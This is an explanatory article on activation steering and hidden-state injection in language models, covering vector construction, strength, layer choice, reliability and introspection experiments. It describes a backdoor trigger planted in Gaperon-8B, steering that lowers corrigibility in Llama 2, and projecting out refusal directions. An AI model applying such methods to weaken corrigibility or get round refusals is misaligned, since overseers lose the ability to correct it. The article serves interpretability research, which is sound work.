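# Activation steering as a way to inject hidden states into language models for interpretability experiments

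## Hidden states, layers and what it means to inject a vector

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. A language model converts text into lists of numbers and transforms those lists in stages until it can predict the next word. Researchers pick one of these stages, write a list of numbers they have chosen (a vector) into the model's internal state, and let the computation continue. Many use the technique to push a model towards some tone, topic or behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, also use it for experiments. Some inject a concept they know and then ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. Others copy an internal state from one model into a second and have the second describe it in words. Both kinds of experiment depend on how information moves through a transformer, the design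 behind nearly all current language models.

### From token to prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, which many papers call an activation. For example, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model of ordinary design, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. It has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

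The model first looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers that becomes the token's initial hidden state. At this point "spring" has the same numbers whether the text is about water or metal coils.

Each layer then makes two additions. Attention collects information from the hidden states of the token itself and of the tokens before it, and adds the result to the token's hidden state. Next comes a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, the MLP operates only on the current position, so attention alone moves information between tokens. Writing $a^{(\ell)}$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ for what attention and the MLP contribute at layer $\ell$, the hidden state after that layer is

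$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and goes round again. One trip from embedding to probabilities is a forward pass.

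*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a transformer pass information across layers and positions. An experimenter who writes into the stream therefore changes the input to everything downstream.

### How far an injected vector travels

Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the hidden state of the tenth token as it leaves layer 16 of 32. Layers 1 to 16 have already processed that token, so their computations don't change. Layer 17 takes the altered state as input and passes the effect on to later layers. The hidden states of tokens one to nine stay the same at every layer, because tokens in these models can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones.

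Tokens eleven onwards can pick up the vector through attention. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, from every token's hidden state. A later token computes a query, compares it with the keys of the tokens before it, and takes in more of the value from tokens whose keys match better. The injection has changed the tenth token's keys and values at layers 17 to 32, so a later token that attends to it at those layers takes in some of the vector's effect. The software that runs these models stores keys and values to avoid recomputing them for each new token, so a single injection into the prompt can keep influencing the whole answer. A vector added after the final layer alters only the prediction at its own position, because no attention layers remain to carry it to later tokens.

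An injection can also affect later computation through the generated text. If it changes which token the model produces, that token is fed back in as an ordinary embedding, so even the lowest layers then process a word that the injection helped to choose. Experiments on self-report must account for this, since a model that has already written a word about the injected concept could infer the concept from its own output.

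An experiment by Kulumba and colleagues shows that injecting a hidden state at the same token can have very little effect at one layer and a large effect a few layers higher. During training, Gaperon-8B's developers planted a trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) that switches the model's output from English to French. The team ran the model with the trigger intact and saved the hidden states. They ran it again with noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, which returned the output to English. Then they repeated the noisy run, swapped in saved hidden states at a chosen layer, and measured how much of the lost preference for French came back. Swapping in the states of all the trigger tokens restored about 100% from the lowest layer up. With the last token's state alone, recovery started low and rose along an S-shaped curve, because attention moves the trigger information into that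 position only between layers 3 and 7.

### Adding a vector and replacing a hidden state

Injection means writing a vector $v$ into a hidden state $h$ during a forward pass. Researchers can add the vector to the hidden state, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the injection strength, or they can replace the hidden state with the vector, giving $h' = v$. "Patching" usually means replacement, which is the method the Gaperon-8B experiment used. A vector added to push the model towards a concept or behaviour is called a steering vector, and researchers usually compute it by comparing hidden states from contrasting texts.

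Adding a vector to a hidden state shifts the state but keeps what the model has already computed about the token. Replacing the state discards that information, though later layers can recover some of the context by attending to neighbouring tokens, whose states are kept. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a framework for patching hidden states into separate prompts, notes that the layers after the patch may also contribute information of their own, so the output may contain information that was not in the patched state. Replacing $h$ with $v$ is algebraically the same as adding $v - h$, which cancels the existing state and so varies from token to token, whereas an ordinary steering vector is the same for every token.

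The purpose of an experiment does not fully determine whether researchers add a vector to the hidden state or replace the hidden state with it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train models to answer questions about hidden states. They add the vectors in their open-weight models but replace the hidden state in Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Weights, prompts and probes

Injecting a vector changes a model's hidden states but not its weights. Weights are the numbers that training sets and every forward pass reuses, whereas hidden states are what those weights produce from a particular text. A fresh run without injection therefore uses exactly the same model as before. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) changes hidden states in one method and weights in another. To interpret a hidden state, it writes that state into a second run of the same model, with the weights untouched.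 To control the model, it adjusts one layer's weights by gradient descent until the layer's output is close to a chosen vector, and that change then affects every prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats the residual stream as a shared coordinate system for analysing both activations and weights.

Editing the prompt also changes hidden states, but only through tokens, which are part of the model's input. An injected vector need not correspond to any text. This is largely why injection is useful for testing self-reports, because a model cannot identify a concept from the prompt if the concept does not appear there. However, an injection can also put a model into states that no prompt would have produced, and odd behaviour in those states may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

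A probe measures hidden states without changing them. Researchers collect hidden states with known labels and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the numbers. Kulumba and colleagues trained French-versus-English probes at every layer of Gaperon-8B, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On text with the Latin trigger, they put the probability of French near zero through most of the middle and late layers, although the model was about to write French. Corrupting the last token's hidden state at any of those layers stopped the model from switching to French. This also damaged the model's general abilities, so the swaps that restored French are better evidence that the signal was there all along and the probes missed it. Probes can also find information that the model holds but never uses. Researchers can test whether a hidden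 state matters by changing it and observing the output.

### Length and direction

Like any vector, a hidden state has a length and a direction. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Dividing a vector by its norm leaves only its direction. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

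In the usual design, each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard size before using it, so the computation depends far more on the state's direction than on its scale (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*). The effect of an added vector therefore depends mainly on how far it turns the state. If the vector is perpendicular to the state, the angle is $\arctan(\|\alpha v\| / \|h\|)$. A vector a tenth as long as the state turns it by about 6 degrees, one of equal length by 45, and one ten times as long by about 84, which leaves little of the original direction.

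The same geometry applies to the updates that the model's own layers add. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, observe that an update which barely rotates a long hidden state can substantially rotate a short one. A very strong injection therefore leaves later layers less able to change the result, in addition to swamping the token's own content. When the hidden state is replaced instead, the length of the new state makes little difference to what the next layer reads, but it affects how easily later layers can rotate that state.

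Hidden states also tend to get longer with depth. Figliolia and Millidge explain that even an update perpendicular to the stream lengthens it, and that only updates pointing consistently against the stream would stop the growth. In *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the norm rises by a factor of 4.3 across the analysed layers of GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports much larger growth, often several orders of magnitude, but it measures from the input embeddings to the final layers, which may explain much of the difference. Even with 4.4-fold growth, a perpendicular vector that turns an early hidden state by 45 degrees would turn a later one by only 13. A multiplier such as "strength 4" therefore means little without the layer and the model, and many researchers state strength relative to the norm of the hidden state. Norm matching rescales the injected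 vector to the length of the hidden state it is added to, which fixes that ratio at one.

McClendon and colleagues describe "massive activations", a handful of entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical, concentrated at a single token, usually the first. These activations can inflate the average norm over a whole text, so anyone who sets injection strength from that average should probably leave that token out.

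### Layer numbers and the names of the models

Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often give a layer's depth as a percentage of the total (layer 16 of 32 is at 50%). Karvonen and colleagues take hidden states from 25%, 50% and 75% depth in models of quite different sizes. Such percentages are approximate. For example, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) puts layer 22 at 62% depth. Qwen3-8B, a model used in the paper, has 36 layers, so layer 22 is at 61% depth, or 64% if numbering starts at zero and layer 22 is the 23rd layer.

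Code often counts layers from zero, which causes confusion. When Karvonen and colleagues inject at "layer 1", they mean the residual stream after the second layer, once both its attention and its MLP have run. Chen and colleagues number the layers from 1 and use "layer 0" for the embedding, whereas for Karvonen and colleagues "layer 0" is the output of the first layer. Kulumba and colleagues count from zero, so the last layer of Gaperon-8B is layer 31, and the layers 3 to 7 that gather its trigger are the fourth to the eighth. An error of one layer rarely matters halfway up a model, but it can matter at the bottom. Bauer and colleagues report that the residual stream at the very first layer points in a markedly different direction from its neighbours, while after that adjacent layers look much alike.

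Experiments that transfer hidden states use two models, or two runs of the same model. The subject model, which is the one under study, processes some text, and the researcher copies a hidden state from it at the source layer. The researcher then inserts that hidden state into the reading model at the injection layer, and the reading model generates a description of it. The two layers do not have to match. Chen and colleagues always inject at layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, whichever layer the hidden state came from, because they hypothesize that layers that add to the same residual stream also share a way of representing information.

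Papers name these roles differently. For example, "target" means the reading model in *Patchscopes* but the subject model in *Activation Oracles*.

| Role | Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | source model | original forward pass | target model |
| Reading model | target model | interpretation forward pass | Activation Oracle |
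| Text for the subject model | source prompt | input prompt | target prompt |
| Text for the reading model | target prompt | interpretation prompt | oracle prompt |
| Source layer | ℓ | ℓ* | ℓ |
| Injection layer | ℓ* | k | "layer 1" |

The symbols clash too: ℓ* marks the injection layer in *Patchscopes* and the source layer in *SelfIE*.

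## Making a steering vector and adding it

Most steering vectors are made by comparing prompts. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a loving text and a hateful one, runs the model on each, and records a hidden state from the same layer in both runs. Subtracting one state from the other removes what they have in common and leaves a vector $v$ for the difference. With several pairs, the researcher averages the differences to get $v$. The researcher then multiplies $v$ by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to hidden states in a new run, $h' = h + \alpha v$, usually at the layer it came from.

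Suppose hidden states contained only three numbers. In the first pair, the loving text gives (4, 1, 2) and the hateful text gives (1, 1, 3), a difference of (3, 0, −1). In the second pair, the loving text gives (2, 3, 1) and the hateful text gives (1, 3, 0), a difference of (1, 0, 1). The average difference is $v = (2, 0, 0)$. Subtraction removed the second number, which differed only between pairs. The third number was lower for the loving text in the first pair and higher in the second, which suggests that it has little to do with love. Averaging removed it, but a vector made from the first pair alone would have included it.

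Now the model runs on a new prompt and reaches the state $h = (0, 3, 4)$, which has length 5. With $\alpha = 1$ the state becomes (2, 3, 4). The added vector is 0.4 times as long as the state and perpendicular to it, so it turns the state by about 22 degrees. With $\alpha = 5$ the state becomes (10, 3, 4), which is a turn of about 63 degrees, and the first number is much larger than the other two. A negative strength moves the state in the opposite direction, so $\alpha = -1$ gives (−2, 3, 4).

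### One pair of prompts

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. The method pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, then subtracts one prompt's hidden states from the other's at each position. It multiplies the resulting vectors by a coefficient and adds them to the hidden states at the first tokens of the user's prompt. The model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When added at the best layer, a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2% to over 90% in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019.

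Turner and colleagues tried various pairs to find ones that worked, and they chose the most compelling of the first three completions for the examples they displayed. The examples therefore show that one pair can be enough, but not how often one pair is enough.

A vector made from a single pair of prompts captures every difference between them, including unintended ones. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and in the phrases they usually appear in. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) note in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that the one-pair method works inconsistently across behaviours and prompts.

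### Averages over many pairs

Panickssery and colleagues' own method, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the answer that does not. The researchers record the hidden state at the answer letter and compute

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(p_i, c_i^{+}) - h(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

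where $p_i$ is the question and $c_i^{+}$ and $c_i^{-}$ are the two letters. They then add $v$ at every token after the user's prompt.

In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector worked much less well. Adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

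Using more pairs makes the vector more consistent, up to a point. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between random samples, while those built from 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99 across samples. Chat models also wrap the user's text in template tokens, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the number of these tokens differs between models, which can change the best token to record from.

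Averaging removes differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but not those that regularly accompany the behaviour, however many pairs there are. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the model's failures are mostly of one class, a vector that contrasts successes with failures will largely capture the difference between the two labels. Adding this vector pushes the model towards a label and does little to improve its reasoning.

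Steering can still depend on the answer format even when the data is balanced. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised whether "A" or "B" stood for the behaviour, which should have cancelled out the effect of the letter. The strength of the steering effect still depended on the letter, and on whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". The letter that was easier to steer towards differed between datasets, so no single correction would remove the bias. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors of this kind as entangled, with several concepts in one direction.

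### Principal components and autoencoder features

Another method is to take the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. In the three-number example, the differences deviate from their average by (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), so the component points along (1, 0, −1) and gives the irrelevant third number as much weight as the first. If every pair differed in exactly the same way, there would be no component to find. Even when the component lines up with the behaviour, its sign is arbitrary, so the researcher has to work out which direction increases the behaviour.

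Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the single vector $v$ that best moves the negative states onto their positive partners, as measured by the average of $\|h^{+} - h^{-} - v\|^2$. The best vector by this measure may not be the best at changing behaviour, but the mean difference also did better on most of their tests with a Llama chat model. For refusal, it reached 90% accuracy, against 64% for the principal component of the differences and 80% for the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two sets of states. For wealth seeking, the gaps were small (62%, 56% and 54%, in the same order).

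Researchers can also get a steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, without contrasting prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder determines which dictionary entries, or features, are active, and its decoder adds up their directions. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. To steer with the feature, they add its decoder direction to the residual stream.

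Steering with a feature of this kind also has unwanted effects, though it sounds more precise than using a difference between prompts. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering a feature whose direction is close to those of many other features also activates those features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) finds that steering one feature usually affects others, and measures how far the change spreads.

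A feature's label can also mislead, because a feature that is active on texts about weddings doesn't necessarily make the model write about weddings. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that respond to the input from features that affect the output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a label that covers when a feature is active but not what it causes. How features are selected probably explains much of the disagreement about how well they steer. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) cites work in which features did worse than plain prompting, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that features can beat simple baselines.

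### Which tokens receive the vector

Turner and colleagues add their vectors at the front of the prompt, Tan and colleagues at the last token, and Panickssery and colleagues at every token after the prompt. Other researchers steer everything, template tokens included. These choices change how much the model can tolerate. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four of them, with the following maximum multipliers:

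| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

The experimenters chose these limits, which are therefore only a rough guide to where each model breaks down. A multiplier of 50 on one token and a multiplier of 3 on all tokens are clearly comparable in some sense, so a paper that reports the multiplier without the positions doesn't fully describe the steering strength. Steering every output token had the same ceiling as steering a single prompt token, which is a little surprising.

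The positions also determine what an experiment tests. If the vector goes into one token early in the prompt, it can affect the answer only if later tokens pick it up through attention, so an effect shows that the model carried the information forward. If the vector goes into the whole prompt, it may also change how the model reads the question. If it goes into every generated token, it acts on each prediction directly and may just make related words more likely. A model that then mentions weddings has not necessarily detected anything unusual, which matters a great deal in experiments on self-report. The last prompt token is a mixed case, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that token's hidden state.

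*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a single position can have so much influence. For a given query, there is always some vector that, when added to one existing token, makes attention return exactly what it would have returned if the prompt had contained extra text. The match holds for later tokens only under certain conditions, which become harder to meet as the extra text gets longer. An ordinary steering vector usually won't be the vector in the theorem, but the result shows that an injection can have the same effect as extra prompt text.

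A steering vector seems to affect later tokens mainly through the values that attention passes along. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered models towards refusal while freezing all attention scores, so the vector could not change which tokens the model attended to. Performance dropped by only 8.83% across three model families. They studied only refusal, and other behaviours could depend more on changes in attention scores.

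### How strong the vector should be

A steering vector has no noticeable effect if it is too weak and makes the text incoherent if it is too strong. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on a range of traits. Trait expression rose at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. The decline in trait expression makes sense, since incoherent text can't express a personality.

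For this reason, researchers need to measure coherence as well as the behaviour. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) steers older models towards the speech of people with aphasia (language loss after brain damage). Experts judged 37 of 90 answers steered towards one type, Broca's aphasia, to be scrambled output from the model. An automatic score for broken grammar might have counted some of those as successes.

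Raw coefficients vary widely between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) searched coefficients up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only up to 500 in a Qwen model, because Qwen's hidden states were much shorter at the layer used. The same coefficient can also have different effects within one model. In a Qwen model studied in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, hidden states had an average norm of about 1,577 over the prompt and 840 over the generated text. A vector of length 1,000 was about 0.6 times the prompt average and 1.2 times the average for generated text. Part of the difference between the two averages may come from a massive activation at the start of the prompt.

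Stating strength relative to the norm avoids most of this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. Here $\alpha = 0.1$ means a push one tenth as long as the state, at any layer and in any model. The paper tests values from 0 to 1.

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model between calm and stormy prose, divides by the layer's mean norm instead and tests values from 0.05 to 0.5. Using the mean norm adds the same vector to every token, which changes the direction of states with large norms less than that of states with small norms. Direction changes more evenly when each token's own norm is used, but a token with a massive activation then receives a very large vector. Norm matching, which is common in reading models, is the per-token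 version with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.

A relative strength still doesn't guarantee a particular effect. In the *Typhoon* experiments, steering from calm to storm was easy, but the reverse was harder. Researchers therefore have to search for a good strength, and if they search using the same questions they report results on, the effect will look better than it is. *Playing Devil's Advocate* splits the questions in half, picks the coefficient on one half, and evaluates mainly on questions from the other. It also tests ten random vectors at each coefficient to show how much of the change would come from adding any vector of that size.

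### How reliable steering is across prompts

Early papers mostly reported average effects, which hid a lot of variation between questions. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering on individual questions across 40 datasets and two chat models. On several datasets, the vector moved the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the questions. Braun and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets and seven ways of writing the prompts used to make the vectors. All seven worked on average, but the vectors moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

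They also found that steering worked best when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, so a wide spread of directions is a warning sign. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, and their average is a shorter vector that fits few of the pairs. Braun (2026) argues in a longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that one fixed direction is too simple to capture some behaviours. If so, collecting more pairs for those behaviours would make the vector more stable but not much better.

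Both studies used multiple-choice questions and small, older models, so the exact fractions may not carry over, but newer work on other tasks has found similar unevenness. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) took 36 vectors from prompts designed to bring out a style and applied them to summaries and emails, where the traits came through much less strongly. In the aphasia experiments, steering succeeded in 22 of 26 coherent answers when the model retold Cinderella, but in only 11 of 25 when the prompt asked about where the speaker lives. Success also depended on the texts used to make the vector. Vectors for general aphasia succeeded 79% of the time when made from descriptions of making a sandwich, and 45% when made from Cinderella stories.

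Da Silva and colleagues tested two related techniques on 36 models to see how much the results varied. Both techniques compress worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym, into a vector and inject it into a run without the examples. The original papers had reported success on a handful of models, but many of the 36 showed no improvement and some got worse, even after an extensive search for good settings.

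Steering fails on individual prompts for more than one reason. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts a failure whenever the model's top prediction is not the target word, and sorts the failures by the geometry of the hidden states. In the most common type (30–90% of failures, depending on the model family), the prompt's hidden state pointed away from the steering direction before steering, which the paper interprets as the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. In another 10–27%, the model was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost no consistent effect. A further 10–35% looked just like successes, except that the target word ranked second to fifth. A softer measure would probably count many of these as partial successes.

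### From steering to cause

When steering works, it provides causal evidence that a probe cannot, because the researcher changes only the hidden state and the behaviour changes as a result. Turner and colleagues conclude that steering vectors establish causality "at least in the limited set of contexts examined", a qualification that matters because results vary so much between prompts. The conclusion also requires a comparison with random vectors, since the effect might otherwise be due to the size of the added vector rather than its direction.

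In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that steering alone shows only that someone can use the vector to control the behaviour. It does not support the further claim that the model has a "refusal direction" which it uses when it refuses. The model may normally produce the behaviour through a different mechanism, and the vector may work by a shortcut or through some other concept mixed into it. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

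Two further kinds of evidence would help. One is whether the direction appears in ordinary runs. Panickssery and colleagues compared their refusal vector with hidden states from unsteered text and found that it matched phrases such as "I cannot help" and pointed away from phrases about the harmful request. This is only a correlation, but it makes it less likely that the vector is something the model never encounters. The other is whether the behaviour weakens when the researcher removes the direction from an ordinary run:

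$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

If refusals drop, and removing a random direction has no such effect, the model was probably relying on something along $\hat{v}$. If refusals don't drop, the model may not use the direction, or it may have another way to produce the same behaviour. Steering with a negative $\alpha$ can't replace this test, because it shifts every state by the same amount whether or not the state had a component along $\hat{v}$.

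Even then, $v$ need not be the only direction that produces the behaviour. Braun and colleagues' seven kinds of prompt produced vectors for the same behaviour that steered about equally well, though some were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For a small injection, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of sensitivities of the scores to the hidden state. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$, and the two cannot be distinguished from the output.

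Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits and saw negligible changes, but the added vectors had length 1, which would barely change the direction of a much longer steering vector. They also report that two sentiment vectors pointing in roughly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) give similar results. This could mean that very different vectors have the same effect, or that neither had much effect.

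Cheng and colleagues' work on refusal suggests that the differences between vectors may matter less than they appear to. Vectors made by different methods acted through interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer, and the methods agreed on a subset of the important entries. They could also set 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. So two vectors with low cosine similarity could share the small part that changes the behaviour and differ mainly in the rest.

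## The depth at which a model is steered

A researcher can add a steering vector at any layer, and most choose one near the middle of the model. The usual reason is that a transformer does different work at different depths. Early layers are still combining tokens into meanings, so they contain little that a vector for an abstract concept can act on. Late layers are already predicting the next token, so a vector added there may change a word but comes too late to change the answer's topic. In the middle, the model already represents the relevant concepts and still has layers left that can use them.

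The idea that steering works best at intermediate layers is a hypothesis, though papers often treat it as settled. Researchers can test it with a layer sweep, which repeats one experiment with the injection at each layer. If it is right, the effect should be weak near the first and last layers and peak somewhere between them.

### Late layers and the next token

The logit lens gives some idea of the layer at which a model's next-token prediction settles. It takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer. This gives the probabilities the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer.

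Da Silva and colleagues applied the logit lens to models answering TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. In most of the models, the correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities through the early layers, then rose sharply at the same layer. Gemma 2 9B was an exception: its top token had a probability close to 100% even in early layers. This may be a measurement error, because the logit lens uses an unembedding matrix that fits the last layer's states and can give misleading results for earlier ones.

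They also measured how much the stream resists each update, using a quantity they call apathy:

$$A(r, h) = \left(1 + \frac{r \cdot h}{\|r\|\,\|h\|}\right)\left(\|r\| - \|h\|\right)$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream and $h$ is the update that attention or the MLP adds to it. Apathy is high when the stream is much longer than the update and the two point in similar directions, so the update barely changes the stream's direction. Apathy began to rise at about the same layer as the top token's probability. This fits the hypothesis, because an injected vector can only shift the final scores unless later updates respond to it and still make a difference.

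An experiment by Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, supports the same conclusion. Lindsey told Claude models to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and compared their hidden states with a vector for that word. The word's representation appeared in certain layers as the models wrote the sentence. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it had faded to the baseline level by the final layer, where it could no longer affect the output. The middle layers of a model can therefore hold content unrelated to the next token.

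### Early layers and meaning

There is less evidence about early layers. In Gaperon-8B, attention combined information from the Latin trigger's tokens at the last token only between layers 3 and 7, so before those layers that token's state could not represent the whole phrase. A vector for a concept that takes several tokens to express might have the same problem in early layers.

Informal trials on Llama-7B in 2023 seem to support this. The experimenter ran a second prompt through the model and added its attention outputs to those of the main run at the same layer. With "I am vegan, I like animals, I like nature" added at layer 20 of 32 and multiplied by 10, the model named a veggie burger as its favourite food. Later layers with a large multiplier worked best, while additions at early layers had almost no effect or turned the output into nonsense. The experimenter tried several multipliers,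 so excessive strength probably doesn't explain all of the nonsense. But the method didn't subtract the attention outputs of a contrasting prompt, so much of what it added was unrelated to the intended concept, and the results may not carry over to ordinary steering vectors.

The layer sweep by Turner and colleagues gave a very different result. Their wedding vector worked even at the first of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers. Its effect rose until layer 6, at about 13% depth, and then declined, although they write that steering works best in the middle layers. When searching for settings for their other vectors, they usually tried layers 6 to 24, which leaves out the upper half of the model.

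The wedding vector may be a special case because it came from a single word whose embedding already carries much of its meaning, and the test was whether the model produced words such as "bride" or "marriage". Injecting that vector at an early layer is a little like adding the word to the prompt. No single word captures sycophancy in this way, and a model has to infer it from how a whole answer relates to the user's opinion. The argument about early layers could hold for concepts like sycophancy and fail for simple topics, which would explain both results. None of these experiments tests that directly.

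### Sweeps on other behaviours

Contrastive Activation Addition gives a result closer to the textbook account. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat at each layer in turn and found the largest effect on multiple-choice answers at around layer 13 of 32.

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, found a later peak on a programming task. They had five models fill in a missing type annotation, a label for the kind of data a variable holds. They took programs that a model got right and renamed variables or types, or deleted other annotations, until it predicted the wrong type. None of these edits changed what the program did. The steering vector was the average difference between hidden states for the original and edited programs, recorded just before the model predicted the type.

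Adding the vector in the later middle layers worked best in all five models. On TypeScript programs with every kind of edit, it corrected 50–60% of the errors, depending on the model, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. A random vector did much worse, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the model.

In concept injection, the researcher adds a known concept's vector to the model's activations and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Lindsey tried this at different layers of Claude Opus 4.1 and counted the trials in which the model noticed the injection before naming the concept. The count was highest about two-thirds of the way through the model. The same layer worked best when the model had to copy a sentence and also report a word that Lindsey had injected over that sentence. When the injection was at a later layer, the model sometimes mentioned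 the concept without recognising it as injected, or recognised it only after saying the word.

A third experiment on the same model had a different best layer. Lindsey wrote a word as the model's answer, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident, but was less likely to do so if Lindsey had injected the word's vector into the conversation before the answer. The injection worked best at a layer slightly past halfway through the model, and was not effective at the layer two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey computed the concept vectors the same way in all three experiments, so the best layer probably depends on what the model has to do with them.

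Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma3-27B most often both detected an injection and named the concept when steered at layer 37 of 62, at strength 4. Detection alone peaks in the middle layers, but naming keeps improving towards the late layers if the researchers begin the model's answer with a statement that it has detected something. That improvement is unsurprising, because a "bread" vector added near the output pushes the model fairly directly towards the word "bread".

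The table gives the layer sweeps for steering and for concept injection.

| Experiment | Model | Number of layers | Intended effect | Best injection depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | 48 | Mention weddings | Layer 6 (13%) |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | Change multiple-choice answers | Around layer 13 (41%) |
| Informal trials, 2023 | Llama-7B | 32 | Blend in a second prompt | Later layers; most examples use layer 20 (63%) |
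| Lucchetti and Guha | Five models, including StarCoderBase-7B | 42 in StarCoderBase-7B | Correct a predicted type | Later middle layers |
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Not public | Notice and name a concept | About 67% |
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Not public | Accept a planted word as intended | Slightly over 50% |
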